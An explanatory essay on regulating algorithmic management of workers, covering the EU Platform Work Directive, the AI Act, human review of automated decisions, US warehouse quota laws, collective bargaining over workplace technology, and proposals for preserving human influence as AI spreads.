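These rules would help a driver whose rating falls below the limit after three bad trips. Someone at the platform would have to decide whether to close the account, and could consider that an accident had blocked the road. The rules would do less for drivers who earn less because they wait longer between trips. Those drivers would benefit mainly if they became employees and national law then counted waiting as working time.

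A directive takes effect through national laws, and most governments are late. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

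Governments can afford the fines for being late to protect whistle-blowers. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany 34 million euros for its delay, about 40 cents per inhabitant.

Platforms may also find ways around the law. In German food delivery, many riders work for subcontractors rather than for the platform whose app directs them. A rider may then have an employment contract with a small firm that has no control over the app. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea.

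### The gap for ordinary jobs

The European Commission counts about 43 million platform workers in the EU. That must include many who do it only occasionally, because platform work makes up 2 to 5% of employment in representative surveys, or roughly 4 to 10 million people. Software allocates shifts or hours for 24% of EU workers, or nearly 50 million people. Most people whose work is managed by software are therefore outside the directive.

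The EU's AI Act covers some of these systems, classing AI as high-risk if it sorts job applications, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or evaluates performance. Most of the duties fall on the companies that make the systems. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that employers mainly have to inform workers in advance and ensure human oversight. A system that calculates a picking rate by simple division may not count as AI under the Act.

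The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, postponed these employment rules from August 2026 to December 2027. It also took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake when someone steps in front of it. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the separate law on machinery. Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban doesn't protect staff at the British call centres that analyse their agents' voices, because those centres are outside the EU.

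The Quality Jobs Act could fill the gap. The European Commission began the second round of consultation in July 2026. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring among the aims. The European Parliament had already asked for a directive on algorithmic management in December 2025. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before they introduce a system and while they use it, to remain responsible for software they buy from others, and to suspend systems that do harm.

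None of this is law, and the Commission has not yet adopted a proposal. As of 7 December, it was due to publish one on 15 December, and unions were already asking for changes, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026). Algorithmic management is only one of the proposal's five subjects. When 800 workers rallied in Brussels on 1 December, the organisers' demands were about subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, according to their press release, published by EFBWW, a federation of building workers' unions. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, five years before the deadline for national laws. If the new proposal takes as long, employees would get their new rights at the end of 2031.

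The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted its first treaty on platform work in June 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli hope it will set a minimum standard worldwide. It will bind only the countries that ratify it, and like the directive, it doesn't cover ordinary employees.

### When human review is a formality

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. That person needs enough time to look into the case, information the software didn't have, and the authority to reach a different decision. From January 2027, California's privacy rules let a business claim that a human was involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers other relevant information and can change the result.

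The company pays for reviewers' time. In an invented example, software recommends closing 1,000 drivers' accounts, 100 of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers earn £25 an hour.

| | Reading the software's summary | Contacting the driver and checking the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews | £833 | £8,333 |
| Wrong closures prevented | 10 | 70 |

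The careful review prevents 60 more wrongful closures, at a cost of £125 for each one prevented. A driver who earns £600 a week would lose far more than £125 while waiting two weeks for an appeal. But the driver bears most of that loss, so the company, like the benefits agency with its faulty form, has reason to choose the cheaper option. A legal right to "human review" changes little if a two-minute review satisfies it.

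Reviewers can also fail when they have plenty of time. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists could see the whole image, whereas a supervisor who sees only a picking rate is much less likely to notice a mistake. Reviewers may do better if they form their own view before they see the software's recommendation.

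A reviewer's authority to overrule a system depends partly on what happens to reviewers who use it. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that it pressed staff to stick to the software's estimates, which the company denies. The Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated systems from dismissal or other punishment for overruling those systems, but it does not cover a supervisor in an ordinary warehouse.

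The managers who most often overruled a hiring test chose people who left sooner, so overruling the software more often isn't always better. This means an employer can't judge a review process just by how many decisions it changes. A better check is to mix some cases known to be wrong in with the real ones and see how many the reviewers catch. Independent appeals are also a useful check. If reviewers confirm 99% of closures of drivers' accounts and a tribunal reverses half of those that reach it, the internal review is probably a formality, even though drivers with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

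Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas and found that an algorithm had deactivated nearly a third of them at least once. Nearly half of those later cleared their names, evidently through some form of review, but only after they had lost access to their jobs. A person who checked the decisions before they took effect could have prevented that loss.

### Limits on pace

An appeal is of little use to a warehouse picker who misses a target because the toilet is a long walk away, if the same thing will happen tomorrow. Several American states have passed laws that regulate the targets themselves. California's, in force since 2022, covers companies with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have similar laws.

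In California the company must describe each quota to workers in writing. It may not punish anyone for missing a quota that it hasn't disclosed, or one that leaves no time for meals, rest breaks or the toilet, including the walk there. Workers who think a quota broke these rules can ask for 90 days of their own speed data. Minnesota's law also orders an investigation when a warehouse's injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average.

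The law would make some difference for the picker in the earlier example, who collected 650 items in seven hours. If the company stopped counting the 12-minute trip to the toilet, the picker's rate would rise from 93 to about 96 items an hour. That is still below the target of 100, because the time spent waiting for the forklift and helping a new colleague would still count. The law also doesn't stop the company from raising the target to 110, as long as it tells workers and they can still take their breaks.

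Enforcement has been modest. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it has no fixed quotas. The dispute shows a weakness in regulating quotas, because a company with no official target can still rank its pickers and warn the slowest, who will hurry just as much as they would under a quota. To find out whether the laws prevent injuries, researchers could compare warehouses in these states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after each law took effect.

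The Platform Work Directive is broader on this point. It forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on platform workers or endanger their health. This ban could cover rankings as well as quotas, but it protects only those who count as employees. Courts will also have to decide how much pressure is undue.

In 2025 California's legislature passed a more general bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

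### Consultation and bargaining

In *consultation*, an employer must inform workers about a plan and listen to their views, but then decides alone. In *collective bargaining*, a union negotiates for a binding agreement and can usually call a strike if talks fail. Some workers also have *codetermination*, which means the employer can't go ahead without their representatives' consent.

Consultation, collective bargaining and codetermination would give workers different powers over a warehouse's plan to introduce scanners with a limit of five minutes between scans. In a consultation, the workers' representative can explain that the toilets are six minutes away, but the manager can still keep the limit. A union with bargaining power can refuse to sign the next pay deal until the limit changes. In Germany, most workplaces with an elected works council would need its agreement before using the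 scanners, because the council has codetermination over technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation panel decides. Many smaller German firms have no works council, so their employees don't have this power.

Since the 1970s, employers in Sweden have had to negotiate with the union before making important changes, but they can still go ahead if the talks fail. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives, and large platforms must also pay for an expert to advise those representatives. An expert can help because representatives who don't understand how the software works will have trouble suggesting improvements.

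Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they first learn about an AI system shortly before their employer installs it. By then the employer has signed a contract, and changing the software would mean paying the supplier again. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore want unions to bargain over the system's design as well as its use.

Their best evidence comes from an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of jobs. The finding matters because employers often expect consultation to slow them down. But the experiment tested only consultation, so it doesn't show that bargaining would work better. German managers are also used to dealing with works councils and know they may need a council's consent later, which may partly explain the result. Three firms are too few to show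 how consultation would work at a company that has never dealt with a union.

The Nordic countries have tried giving workers influence over design for longer. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard so that its members could understand the systems their employers were planning. Their work led to agreements that gave workers a right to information in language they could understand. In 1975 a national agreement between unions and employers let workers elect "data stewards" to represent them on new technology.

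Some unions found that they could only accept or reject what suppliers had already built, so in the UTOPIA project (1981–85), Nordic graphic workers' unions and researchers designed their own software for laying out newspaper pages. Typographers tried out the work with paper and cardboard mock-ups before anyone wrote the program, while the design was still easy to change. Designers in many countries took up these methods, but the software had little commercial success. The project shows that workers can help design good tools, but it is weaker evidence that employers will buy them.

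American unions have won limits on particular technologies through ordinary bargaining. The 2023 contract between the Teamsters and the delivery company UPS restricts cameras that film drivers in the cab. Many Amazon delivery drivers have to accept such cameras. That year, Hollywood's screenwriters also went on strike and won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI, though they may use it if the studio agrees. Both unions represented workers whom employers could not easily replace. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, compared with more than half in Sweden and Denmark.

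### What employers object to

According to Pape, the employers' group BusinessEurope warned the Commission against regulation that harms competitiveness or undermines negotiations between employers and unions. It also thinks that job quality in Europe is already generally good. That doesn't help a clerk who can't find out why their score fell, but the concern about the cost of regulation deserves more attention. A small shop that uses a program to draw up its rota could face the same paperwork as a company that ranks 10,000 pickers. Newsom raised much the same objection in his veto.

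Lawmakers can reduce this burden by regulating systems according to what they do to people. A rota program would need little more than a notice to staff, while software that can cut pay or close accounts would need a risk assessment and a properly staffed appeals process. Such rules would also cover harmful systems that contain no AI.

Platforms have a stronger argument about flexibility, since having to pay employees for waiting would give them a reason to restrict drivers' hours. The effects of employment rules can be serious. Deliveroo left Spain after a 2021 law presumed that delivery riders were employees, although it was also far behind its competitors there. But the flexibility argument doesn't apply to rules that make platforms explain their decisions and review them properly, because self-employed drivers could still choose their hours. The directive already gives these drivers many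 of the same protections against automated decisions as employees.

### Preserving influence in the long run

Workplace rights assume that an employer still needs workers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens if that changes, and their paper on gradual disempowerment suggests three kinds of response.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes that researchers measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking AI's share of economic activity and its part in government decisions. It also proposes limits on AI's influence. Governments could require human decisions on critical matters, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax the income from AI and use it to help people take part in the economy. To strengthen human control, the paper recommends faster and more representative democracy, AI systems whose output people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for people's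 interests.

Competition between countries is a problem for the limits. AI delegates would avoid that problem only if they were as capable as less trustworthy AI, and Davidson and Krueger disagree about whether they would be. Measurement has fewer obstacles, and some of the data already exist.

| Possible measure | Is it available now? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income paid as wages | Yes, in national statistics | It also moves for reasons that have nothing to do with AI |
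| Share of government revenue from taxes on work | Roughly, from tax statistics | A government might need workers less and still answer to voters |
| Share of wrong decisions that human reviewers catch | Only where an organisation runs tests | Reviewers may be more careful during a test |
| How long an organisation can operate without its AI | Only from breakdowns or drills | Coping for a day is easier than coping for a year |
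| Share of published text that AI wrote | Poorly, because detection is unreliable | A person may have decided what the text should say |

The first two measures track how much the economy and the state need people. The next two track more closely what people can do, so they could give an earlier warning. For example, a hospital's wage bill might hardly change while its doctors forgot how to work without the software. But once a government rewarded organisations for a good score, they would start aiming for the score itself, which would make it a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law).

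Workplace remedies could reduce this larger risk by keeping people able to question and change the systems around them, but they could also increase it by making workers more expensive to employ. Suppose a worker costs £40,000 a year and a machine that could do the same job costs £42,000. If new rules add £3,000 to the cost of managing the worker by software, the machine becomes cheaper. The employer may then replace its workers, and a works council that could have blocked a scanner would lose its members. Whether this happens depends on how close the job already is to being automated and how much the rules cost. If the German experiment is a guide, consultation doesn't have to reduce productivity.

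Even good working conditions would not stop a state from ignoring citizens it no longer needed. Aloisi and De Stefano propose a duty to suspend harmful systems, which is probably the remedy most clearly connected to the larger risk. An employer can meet this duty only by keeping the staff, records and skills needed to work without the software. Regulators could check this with drills. Many hospitals already practise working on paper in case their computers fail, and they could also practise working without their AI systems before the last doctors who remember the old methods retire.
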